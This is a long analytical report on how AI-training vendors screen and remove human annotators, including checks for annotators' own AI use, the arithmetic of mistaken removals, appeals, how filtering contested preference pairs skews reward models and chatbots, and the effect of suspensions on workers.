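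These checks suit a project that asks for personal opinions, because none of them compares an annotator's preferences with anyone else's. Someone with unusual taste can pass by reading carefully and explaining her choices. However, the checks favour people who write well in English, since everyone had to give reasons in English so that the vendor could audit them. The vendor screened for some English proficiency, but an Italian annotator might still struggle to explain a clear preference. If she used translation software, an auditor might suspect that AI had written the whole explanation.

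### Suspected AI use

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that contractors had lost work on OpenAI projects for using AI. The article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One document indicated that projects could include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three interviewed said that people had lost their jobs or places on projects for this, and one said it happened "all the time".

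One set of instructions for contractors who review annotators' work barred them from using AI detectors such as GPTZero, which it described as unreliable. Reviewers were instead to look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, frequent em dashes and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell annotators why they were under suspicion, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Reviewers were also barred from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation.

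A pattern of signs is better evidence than a single sign such as em dashes, which plenty of people use. How much better depends on whether the signs are independent. If each of three signs appears in 20% of honest annotators' work and the signs are independent, all three will appear together in only 0.8% of that work. But a practised writer may work quickly, use em dashes and repeat phrases from the guidelines. If the same honest annotators tend to show all three signs, the share could be close to 20%.

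Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It said it immediately removes experts from a project once it confirms that they used AI to complete a task. Mercor did not explain in its statement what counts as confirmation, which matters a great deal if the main evidence is writing style.

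One contractor admitted having used AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The article is therefore good evidence that people break the rule and that companies enforce it, but it doesn't show how often reviewers accuse the wrong person. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the article, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

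A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A check for AI use would miss this person. Gold questions would work much better, because someone who always picks the worst response will get nearly all of them wrong.

Strict rules against AI exist because the customer is paying for human judgement. Mindrift, a platform that sells human-generated content, forbids AI on its tasks unless the instructions explicitly allow it. A requester who allowed AI only for polishing explanations would find it hard to tell whether an annotator had also used it to choose the better response. A complete ban avoids that problem, but it also covers an annotator who made her own choice and used software only to correct her grammar.

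### How many removals are mistakes

A fairly accurate check can still remove many innocent people if few annotators break the rule. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 annotators use AI against the rules, and that a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It would remove about 45 offenders and 48 innocent people, so slightly more than half of the removals would be mistakes.

The result changes a lot with the share of offenders, even if the check stays the same:

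| Annotators who break the rule | Offenders removed, per 1,000 annotators | Innocent people removed | Innocent share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |

Strict enforcement is therefore easier to justify on a project with a serious cheating problem. But a requester can't tell from the number of removals how many were mistakes. In the 5% case, half of the annotators removed did nothing wrong, but the removals amount to about 9% of all annotators, well below the 20% that Toloka treats as a warning sign.

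The requester could have a person review the 93 flagged cases before removing anyone. If the reviewer upholds the flags on 90% of the real offenders and 20% of the innocent people, the project removes about 41 offenders and 10 innocent people. The review lets a few more offenders stay but prevents most of the wrongful removals, and the reviewer reads 93 cases instead of 1,000.

Review works only if the reviewer adds new evidence. A reviewer who looks at the same em dashes that caused the flag will probably reach the same conclusion. If reviewers uphold 80% of the flags against innocent people, 38 innocent people still lose their work. Asking colleagues may not help much either. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. The question is leading, and colleagues who see earlier replies may follow them.

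Companies describe different mixtures of automation and human review. Toloka's customer page *Anti-fraud & quality management* describes automated detection, after which staff investigate each case. In its guide for annotators, Toloka describes an automated anti-fraud system and promises that staff will review a permanent ban if the annotator contacts support. iMerit's *Project Release and Termination* reserves removal from its Scholars platform for serious cases such as misconduct or plagiarism, and treats a change of project role separately.

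Automatic rules take little work to run and apply equally to everyone, so they work well for speed limits and short bans. A permanent ban for suspected AI use needs stronger evidence, because the accusation depends on interpretation and a mistake does much more harm.

### What an appeal needs

Review before removal covers every flagged annotator, whereas an appeal helps only those who make one. If half of the 48 wrongly flagged annotators appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 19 return and 29 remain disqualified.

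An annotator can't appeal against a ban she doesn't know about. If a requester on Toloka hasn't set up notifications, a banned annotator can't tell whether she has been banned or the requester has run out of tasks. To appeal, she also needs to know the reason for the ban. Toloka lets annotators read the requester's comment on a rejected answer, but only the requester can read the comment on a ban. In Toloka's example of a ban for answering too fast, the comment is "More than 4 quick responses", although four are enough to trigger the ban. An annotator who could see that comment and her own response times could point out the discrepancy.

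The annotator must then be able to offer relevant evidence. Yandex's task platform may ask for a written explanation, a recording that shows a technical fault or a photo that confirms the person's identity. Such evidence can settle a dispute about a broken page or a false identity, but a photo or screen recording can't easily prove that an annotator thought about an answer.

Appeals often go to the person who made the decision. CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* tells participants to contact the researcher who rejected their work, and the company leaves the two of them to settle the dispute. This is a reasonable first step because the researcher knows the task best and may quickly spot a mistake, but a researcher who wrote a faulty answer key may defend it. HumanSignal's *How Disputes and Appeals Work* instead tells contractors to send details to the company's support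 team, which reviews the case.

Toloka's 2023 instructions give annotators seven days to appeal a rejection and requesters 14 days to respond, with a separate appeal for each task. An annotator blocked for 15 days over rejected work could therefore serve the whole block before getting an answer.

A successful appeal should undo everything that followed from the error. On Mechanical Turk, according to Amazon Web Services, a requester who reverses a rejection pays the worker and updates the worker's record. The requester also has to pay Amazon's fee, which gives them a small reason not to admit the mistake. The record matters because two mistaken rejections in 100 tasks are enough to put a worker below the 99% approval rate that some requesters require. If a gold question was faulty, the platform should correct the scores of everyone who missed it, as Appen does, not just that of the person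 who complained.

Platforms have good reasons for secrecy, but it makes many of these steps harder. Toloka warns that "advanced frauds" can learn to pass gold questions while giving useless answers to real tasks. If an appeal reveals which questions were tests, the requester could have to pay for new ones. The instructions to reviewers of OpenAI work apply the same reasoning to signs of AI use.

An innocent annotator can't answer an accusation nobody has explained. If the letter mentions only "authenticity", she doesn't know whether to explain her punctuation, her speed or a phrase she took from the guidelines. HumanSignal's *How we're different from other platforms* lists accounts "deactivated without explanation" among the industry's common frustrations, though the company is trying to attract annotators from its competitors and so has a reason to criticise those competitors.

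A platform could keep its tests secret and still hold a useful appeal. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision could see the answer key, the timings and the signs that caused suspicion. The platform could then ask the annotator to explain her answers to a mix of failed gold questions and ordinary tasks, so she wouldn't learn which were tests. If she could defend an answer from the guidelines, the reviewer would have a reason to recheck the key. Someone suspected of using AI could complete a similar task on a video call. Such an appeal would take too much staff time to offer for every three-day ban, but it would be reasonable before a permanent ban or the loss of earnings.

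## What the rules do to the data and the models

When a requester disqualifies an annotator and discards her answers, the remaining answers give a better picture of what careful people think if she was clicking at random, but a worse one if she answered carefully and disagreed with the others. Requesters face the same trade-off when they keep the annotators but delete the items that divided them.

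### Removing annotators who disagree

In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested how well requesters can find spammers from their answers alone. The test needed data that still included the spammers' answers, which researchers usually delete or lose. Only two of the 22 datasets the team considered were suitable and still available.

In the first, DICES-350, 123 annotators rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The dataset's creators had marked 19 of the annotators (15%) as spammers. The second was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork on a seven-point scale. Its creators had marked 40 of the workers (19%) as spammers. Both sets of creators had identified spammers using several kinds of evidence, including manual checks and attention checks.

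Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three scores: the competence estimate from MACE, the worker quality score from CrowdTruth, and each person's average kappa with everyone else. They removed the lowest scorers in increasing numbers and compared the results with removing people at random.

Accuracy here is the share of annotators whom a method correctly classified as spammers or non-spammers. Most annotators are genuine, so removing nobody is already 85% accurate on DICES and 81% on the survey. A filter can beat that only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

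On the survey, none of the methods beat the baseline at any cut-off. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below it. These results imply that a requester who knew DICES had 19 spammers, and removed the 19 lowest-scoring annotators, would have lost at least 10 genuine ones. A larger cut may catch a few more spammers, but it removes genuine annotators faster.

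The filters also narrowed the range of opinion. The team measured this partly by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and highest when the answers are evenly spread. If ten people split 6 to 4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and if a filter removes two of the four in the minority, it falls to 0.81. All three methods generally lowered entropy as they removed more people, CrowdTruth most quickly, while random removal did not.

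Removing people who click at random would also lower entropy, so lower entropy isn't always a loss. The researchers therefore compared the average answer to each item after filtering with the average among the non-spammers. On the survey, the two averages stayed close while the filters removed fewer than 5% of annotators, then diverged. On DICES, CrowdTruth moved the filtered average away from the non-spammers' average much faster than the other methods did. The researchers conclude that requesters who want to preserve variation should remove fewer than 5% of annotators with such methods.

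The evidence comes from only two datasets, and their spam labels are uncertain. If some of the "spammers" were honest people who had failed a check, the filters' failure to catch them matters less. Sixteen survey questions also provide little data for any method. Both datasets asked for judgements on which people legitimately differ, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with correct answers. The 5% limit does not apply to removals based on other evidence. Meta's researchers, for example, removed about 9% or 10% of their annotators from Community Alignment for failing attention tests and giving poor reasons.

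### Why spammers can look more regular than dissenters

Agreement scores catch spammers best when they answer at random. But someone who wants to finish quickly may give the same answer every time, and if that answer is the most common one, it will often match other labellers' answers.

Suppose annotators label responses as safe or unsafe. On half of the items, 90% of careful annotators say "safe", and on the other half only 60% do. The table shows how often three people would match a randomly chosen careful annotator.

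| Annotator | Matches a careful annotator |
|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" without reading | 75% |
| Typical careful annotator | 67% |
| Careful annotator who finds all the contested responses unsafe | 65% |

A requester who removed the lowest scorers would remove the dissenter first and the spammer last.

In both real datasets, most spammers varied their answers about as much as genuine annotators did, so the scores could not separate the two groups. The spammers who did stand out, most clearly on DICES, had unusually low entropy because they kept giving the same answer.

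Fleisig and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods clearly beat removing nobody, and their accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody. The researchers attributed this to how often that answer matches other people's. Their explanation is less convincing for kappa, which corrects for chance and should give a score of zero to someone whose answers never vary.

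MACE detected every constant spammer on DICES because it can represent an annotator who always chooses one option. It failed on the survey because most of the questions there had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave that answer looked competent.

### Removing contested items

Some requesters keep all their annotators but discard items on which the annotators disagree. For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test of reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students judged each pair of outputs against a written criterion and could call it a tie. The team first discarded 23% of instances because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

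*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) required unanimous labels. It tests whether an AI system that remembers a user's preferences ignores them when they don't suit the situation. For example, a user who likes jokes probably doesn't want one in a letter to a court clerk. Three of the paper's authors labelled each preference as appropriate or inappropriate for the situation. They agreed on 94.3% and removed the rest, which were mostly borderline cases. The team had also cut its list of situations from 49 to 39, keeping those on which judgements were fairly stable and excluding, for example, a message to a former partner about shared responsibilities. The high rate of agreement therefore partly reflects the choice of situations.

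Both projects built tests for finished models, and leaving disputed answers out of a test makes sense. A model that disagrees with two of three annotators on a close question hasn't clearly made a mistake. But without those questions, a high score shows only how the model handles clear cases.

A unanimity rule also lets some contested items through. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer the long answer to the necklace question. Three randomly chosen annotators will all pick the same response 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and when they do, the pair will stay in the dataset and look uncontested. In 23% of those cases, the unanimous choice will be the less popular short answer. With five annotators, the chance of unanimity falls to 9%. But a stricter rule also deletes more clear items. If one response is plainly better and each annotator picks the wrong one 10% of the time, a three-annotator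 unanimity rule will delete 27% of such pairs.

Filters on training data raise a different problem, because the model is never trained on the items they remove. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), a large open preference dataset, the team kept the three closest annotations per sample, as in the necklace example, and removed annotations from people whom it did not trust or whose agreement with others was consistently low.

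*HelpSteer2-Preference* also dropped the 10% of tasks whose three closest scores were more than two points apart, such as −1, 2 and 3. It then excluded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average score rounded to zero. Together these steps removed about 30% of the tasks and left 7,118 pairs.

Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the team removed outlying scores and tasks with widely spread scores, and to 0.878 after it excluded the zeros. The team takes the first increase as evidence that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

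The filtering itself produces part of the increase in agreement. On a two-way question, any five answers include at least three that match, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement even if people answered at random. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that NVIDIA used, but a kappa calculated after this kind of filtering still doesn't measure how much all the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for the 40,476 pairs in the later HelpSteer3-Preference. They credit strict recruitment, the removal of poor performers and the filtering, but the kappa doesn't separate the effects of the three.

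### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Suppose five annotators compare the two necklace responses and three prefer the long one. The developer can give the reward model all five votes, give it only the majority's choice, or drop the pair.

Training adjusts the model's scores to minimise a loss, which is a measure of how badly the scores predict the labels. Let g be the score of the long response minus that of the short one, and let σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g) be the Bradley-Terry probability that someone prefers the long response. With all five votes, the loss is

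L(g) = −0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(g)).

This is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, which gives g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model then predicts exactly the split that the annotators produced.

When a model is trained on only the majority label, the loss is −ln σ(g), where g is the score of the response the majority preferred minus the score of the other. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no gap is large enough to minimise it.

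*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, so that a best set of scores always exists. The table applies this formula to this single pair.

| What the model sees | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five votes | Gap 0.41 (60%) | Gap 0.40 (60%) | Gap 0.34 (58%) |
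| Majority label only | No limit | Gap 3.9 (98%) | Gap 2.1 (89%) |
| Nothing, because the pair was dropped | No information | No information | No information |

Each percentage is the model's predicted chance that someone prefers the long response. With a majority label, this chance depends almost entirely on the strength of the penalty and hardly at all on the annotators. Developers can also limit the gap by training briefly. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* team trained its Bradley-Terry models for only one pass through the data because further passes led to overfitting.

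A real reward model also learns from many similar pairs, which restrains it further. If thousands of pairs like the necklace one each go to a new panel, drawn from a population that prefers long answers 60% of the time, some panels will have a majority for the short answer by chance. Their labels will partly offset the others.

| Labels used for training | Share favouring the long response | Score gap this implies |
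|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.77 |
| Only pairs on which three annotators agree | 77% | 1.22 |
| Only pairs on which five annotators agree | 88% | 2.03 |

On this kind of pair, majority labels nearly double the gap. A unanimity rule multiplies it by the number of annotators, because the odds that a unanimous panel of n annotators chose the long response are 1.5^n. Contested items that the filter fails to remove give the model a stronger preference than the raw votes would.

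Dropping every contested pair avoids this exaggeration but doesn't make the model neutral about length, because it will still score long and short responses using what it learned from other data. If longer responses tend to win the uncontested pairs because they are more complete, the model may favour length in the contested ones too.

### Experiments with contested comparisons

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of diverging preferences supplied the necklace pair, tested whether reward models can identify contested comparisons. They had to get the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from the datasets' creators, because both datasets had been published only with combined labels. Researchers can't run this kind of study on a dataset if the individual votes are gone.

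The team trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using majority labels for some and every annotator's label for others. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Training on every label made the models less confident, as expected from the arithmetic. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted probability for the model's preferred response was 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%.

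However, the models were no better at telling contested pairs from uncontested ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a smaller score gap to a randomly chosen contested pair than to a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing would score 0.5. For this test, they counted a pair as contested only if annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

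| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Trained on all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The first two rows are ordinary Bradley-Terry models, and both did slightly worse than guessing. The calculation of 0.41 is therefore a limited guide to how such models will perform, because it assumes that the model can fit each pair separately. These models had to predict how divided people would be from the text of a new pair. Training on all the labels seems to have lowered their confidence in general without helping them predict which pairs would divide people.

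The third model predicts both how good people think a response is on average and how much their opinions vary. It identified contested pairs better than chance, though its AUROC was a modest 0.615, and it predicted individual annotators' choices about as well as the other models. A developer can train such a model only if the dataset keeps the individual labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or her interpretation of the instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives.

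This rule counts how many people prefer a response, but not how much the choice matters to them. In the paper's hypothetical example, students rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning it adds 3.2 points per student on average. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model learns to score leaving it out higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

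Keeping every individual vote would not change this result, because votes don't record the size of the benefit. Asking how much better a response is, as the HelpSteer projects do, might help a little. The researchers also warn that the opposite mistake, a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

They then ran an experiment on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other, and a model trained on both halves gets no label showing which standard applied. The researchers tested the reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

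| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, predicts a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, predicts a range and uses its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both halves blended the two standards and preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. Predicting a range of scores gave worse results at first. Results improved when the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range, which penalises a response that does well on one standard and badly on the other.

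The conflict in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, so it isn't direct evidence about minority opinion. It does show that disagreement can contain information about risk, which a developer would lose by deleting every pair on which the two standards conflicted.

### Evidence that filtering helps

Of these projects, *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the best evidence for filtering. The team trained its reward model on the filtered data, repeated the training with less filtering, and scored each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two responses.

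| Training data | Overall | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| Widely spread tasks put back | 92.7 | 84.2 | 94.6 |
| All annotations used as well | 92.3 | 82.2 | 95.0 |

Filtering produced a better model from fewer examples. The gain is small, but the score without filtering was already 92.7, and filtering closed about one-seventh of the 7.3-point gap to 100. The team concludes that a smaller, cleaner dataset is better than a larger, noisier one.

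The result deserves some caution because a one-point difference is not far above what chance could produce on a test of this size. For each version, the team also reported whichever of several saved models scored highest on RewardBench, so it used the same test to select the models and to evaluate them. About seven months later, Wang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, described RewardBench as no longer relevant for evaluating top models. The best scores had passed 95%, and some tasks contained accidental clues, such as mathematics tasks in which correct and incorrect responses presented their final answers in different formats.

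Each RewardBench task has one response marked as better. Removing contested pairs from the training data should raise a model's score on such a test, but the score can't show whether the model has become worse at representing divided opinion. Filtering may well improve a model's judgement of mathematics while exaggerating its preference for long answers.

Zhang and colleagues' results provide some independent support for combining votes. Their accuracy measure counts every annotator's label, including minority labels, yet models trained on majority labels still did slightly better than those trained on all labels, by 1.5 points and half a point. These differences are too small to settle the question with 500 test pairs per dataset, but there is no sign that majority labels made the models less accurate overall.

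The case for quality control in general is stronger. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that reward models trained on HH-RLHF, on the volunteer-built Open Assistant dataset or on the original *HelpSteer* did not exceed 60% on RewardBench's difficult chat tasks, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone. But a developer with data as noisy as the older datasets would have good reason to accept some loss of minority opinion.

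Evaluation by AI judges adds a similar bias towards one answer. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of responses from MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). They then examined 50 of the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. For 21 of these, annotators would probably disagree about whether a model should comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer who tested a more cautious model on this benchmark could wrongly conclude that its training had failed.

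### Whose views disappear

Measures such as entropy show how much opinion a filter removes, but not whose. That depends partly on who the annotators were. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators were all based in the United States, so no filter could have preserved views from elsewhere. HelpSteer3-Preference had a far more international group of annotators and included 13 natural languages besides English.

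Even so, the rule that leaves zeros out of training probably removes a larger share of the multilingual pairs than of the English ones. On the English-language parts of the dataset, which Scale AI's annotators labelled, scores cluster around −2 and 2. On the multilingual part, where the vendor was Translated, they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and left less difference between responses.

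A filter based on agreement could also remove a social group without using any information about who belongs to it. Suppose a group makes up 20% of annotators, and on certain questions 80% of its members prefer response B while 80% of everyone else prefers A. On these questions, a member of the group will match a randomly chosen annotator 39% of the time, compared with 61% for someone outside it. With enough such questions, a rule that removed the fifth of annotators with the lowest agreement would remove nearly the whole group.

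That example is hypothetical, but groups do differ on some of the questions that annotators answer. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judgements of offensive language and social acceptability vary with people's backgrounds and identities. They also found that annotators often disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse a request. A group's views are therefore likely to be lost from safety data, though the extent would depend on the group's size and on how the requester scores agreement.

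### From reward models to chatbots

The experiments above measured changes in datasets and reward models. Any claim about whether the same changes reach the chatbots people use is mostly an inference. The outcome depends on the last step of training, in which the developer adjusts the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose the model starts equally likely to give the long and the short necklace answer, and the penalty has weight β. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty favours the long answer by odds of e^(g/β), where g is the score gap. With a gap of 0.41 and β = 1, the odds are about 1.5 to 1, so the model gives the long answer 60% of the time, as the annotators would. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the long answer 98% of the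 time.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* used a weight of 0.01 for its best chatbot. Real training stops well before the theoretical optimum, but the calculation shows that even if a reward model perfectly captures how annotators split, the chatbot trained on it could still give the majority's preferred answer nearly every time. Keeping individual votes is therefore not enough to preserve the split in the chatbot's answers if the developer trains it to maximise a single score.

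NVIDIA's work comes closest to a complete chain of evidence. The team trained a reward model on the filtered data, used that model to train a chatbot and released both. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Zhang and colleagues later tested the reward model on MultiPref and found an AUROC of 0.400, meaning it gave strongly contested pairs a larger score gap than other pairs about 60% of the time.

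The chatbot's responses also became 27% longer on average, from 1,729 characters to 2,200. When the team trained the same starting model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, its responses became shorter, so the majority's taste for length may not explain the increase. The longer responses also did well on a benchmark that corrects for length, which the team takes as a sign that the extra text was useful. Both chatbots learned from filtered data, so comparing them can't isolate the filter's effect. To do that, researchers would need to train two chatbots in the same way, one with the contested pairs and one without, and have people who disagree about what a good answer is judge them.

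## What the rules do to annotators

When a platform removes a careful annotator by mistake, she may lose her income and sometimes money she has already earned. Evidence of these losses comes mostly from surveys and interviews with people who chose to take part. Many of them also complain about low pay and short deadlines, which would be problems even if nobody scored the work.

### Unpaid tests and unclear scores

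*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included search raters, content writers and internet safety evaluators as well as people who train chatbots, so the results aren't only about preference comparisons.

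Fifty-three percent of the respondents said they were not paid for time spent on qualification tests. One, who had worked for several platforms including Outlier, pointed out that people can pass a test and still get no work. Training also went unpaid for 26% of all respondents and 56% of the independent contractors.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes how unpaid training lowered one annotator's hourly pay. A man in Brighton, whom the reporters call John, evaluated chatbot responses for Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged about $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage.

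Requesters have good reason to test and train annotators before trusting their answers, but they could pay annotators for that time. Fairwork (2025), a rating of online work platforms by researchers in Oxford and Berlin, reports that Appen has reduced its unpaid assessments.

Many annotators don't know what standard they have to meet once they have qualified. In the American survey, 14% of respondents said their employer's metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Platforms' need to keep gold questions secret doesn't fully explain this, because an annotator can know the pass mark and her current score without knowing which questions were tests.

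A clear target can also be unreasonable. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had almost no training and were expected to reach 97% accuracy, using guidelines that didn't cover the range of responses they had to judge. If a vendor checked 50 answers, a rater who is right 95% of the time would have about a 28% chance of reaching that target.

A former Outlier annotator, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more good work. Suppose reviewers have passed nine of an annotator's answers and wrongly failed a tenth. Her score is 90%, and she needs ten more passes in a row to reach 95%. She can only get them if ten more tasks are available and no reviewer repeats the mistake.

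### Suspended annotators

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. If everyone answered the question, that is about 50 people, of whom about 44 went unpaid. The text gives the 31% as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is wrong. The headline figure for respondents who worry about meeting their financial responsibilities is 86%, but the detailed figures (63% often and 26% sometimes) add up to 89%. These discrepancies are small, but the percentages are best read as approximate.

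A suspension may be justified. When annotators miss a target, vendors often suspend them until they have taken another test, and some of the 50 may have done poor work. The interviews show more about what happens when an annotator disputes the reason.

One former Outlier annotator logged in to find they had been suspended for violating community guidelines. Support sent a reply that looked like an automated template and didn't address the case. The annotator then wrote to a favourite manager, mainly to say goodbye, and the manager got the suspension lifted after the annotator had gone three months without work. The annotator concluded that an automated system had flagged the account and that nobody had reviewed the flag until someone with influence disputed it. This is plausible, but Outlier's reason for the suspension is unknown.

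Another interviewee said a colleague lost access to an account holding close to $1,000 and got it back two years later. This story is second-hand, and it doesn't include the platform's reason either.

AlgorithmWatch reports that an Outlier annotator in India compared pairs of responses from AI models for about five hours a day over roughly three days. The first $5 hadn't arrived after a week, but the annotator kept working and earned about $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account without paying anything, saying in an email that the annotator had breached its policy. The annotator asked for an explanation but didn't get a proper response.

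AlgorithmWatch's reporters asked Outlier about allegations of wage theft, and the company replied without answering their specific questions. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, described the work as a flexible way to earn additional income and said that tens of thousands of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the past year. Zhu's account may well be true, but it doesn't explain why this annotator earned nothing.

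### How many removals were wrong

None of the three removals described in the interviews is a confirmed mistake, because no outsider compared the annotator's work with the platform's evidence. Two of the three people got their accounts back, though one of these cases comes from a second-hand report. The reversals suggest errors but don't prove them, since a manager may have given someone a second chance.

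That is a very small number, but it is weak evidence of how common wrongful removals are. To confirm one, an investigator would need the annotator's answers, the answer key and the reason for the flag, and platforms rarely release all three. Confidentiality agreements also discourage annotators from describing the tasks. Some wrongful removals almost certainly happen, since no check is perfect, but their number is unknown.

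The 31% suspension rate can't be applied to annotators in general. The union and TechEquity piloted the survey with union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, where people with a grievance may be more likely to see it and respond. If 10% of all annotators had been suspended, and they were four times as likely as the rest to take part, about 31% of respondents would report a suspension.

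The survey could also understate the harm to annotators. Someone whom a platform banned for good may have left the field and never seen the survey, and current workers may fear losing their jobs if they speak out. AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 people on four continents and interviewed over 50, which makes it less likely that they mistook one unusual story for a pattern. But they were looking for exploitation, and they didn't choose their interviewees at random.

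Workers' testimony is better evidence of how a removal affects them. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that suspensions were among the main strains of the job. She accepted that platforms hide their reasons to stop scammers, but thought honest workers deserved to know why they were losing their livelihood. Another interviewee called suspension one of the biggest fears, because suspended workers don't always get the money in their accounts.

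Some annotators would struggle to find other work. In the survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees described people who do this job because illness or caring for relatives rules out other jobs. The survey didn't separate the stress caused by scoring from the stress caused by deadlines, unstable income and violent content, which respondents also found distressing.

### A chance to object

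Fairwork gives a broader view of whether annotators can challenge a decision. Its researchers gave 16 platforms scores out of 10, using public documents, evidence from managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries, conducted between February 2024 and January 2025. For 11 of the platforms, they recruited workers through the platforms themselves, which reduces the reliance on activist networks. The researchers acknowledge that the sample still isn't representative.

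One point was for communication and due process, including a way to appeal against penalties such as deactivation. Eight platforms earned it, but most were marketplaces for freelance work. Of five platforms that supply annotators, only Translated did:

| Platform | Score out of 10 | Pays for all completed work | Clear terms and conditions | Due process and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
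| Prolific | 5 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Appen | 3 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Remotasks | 2 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
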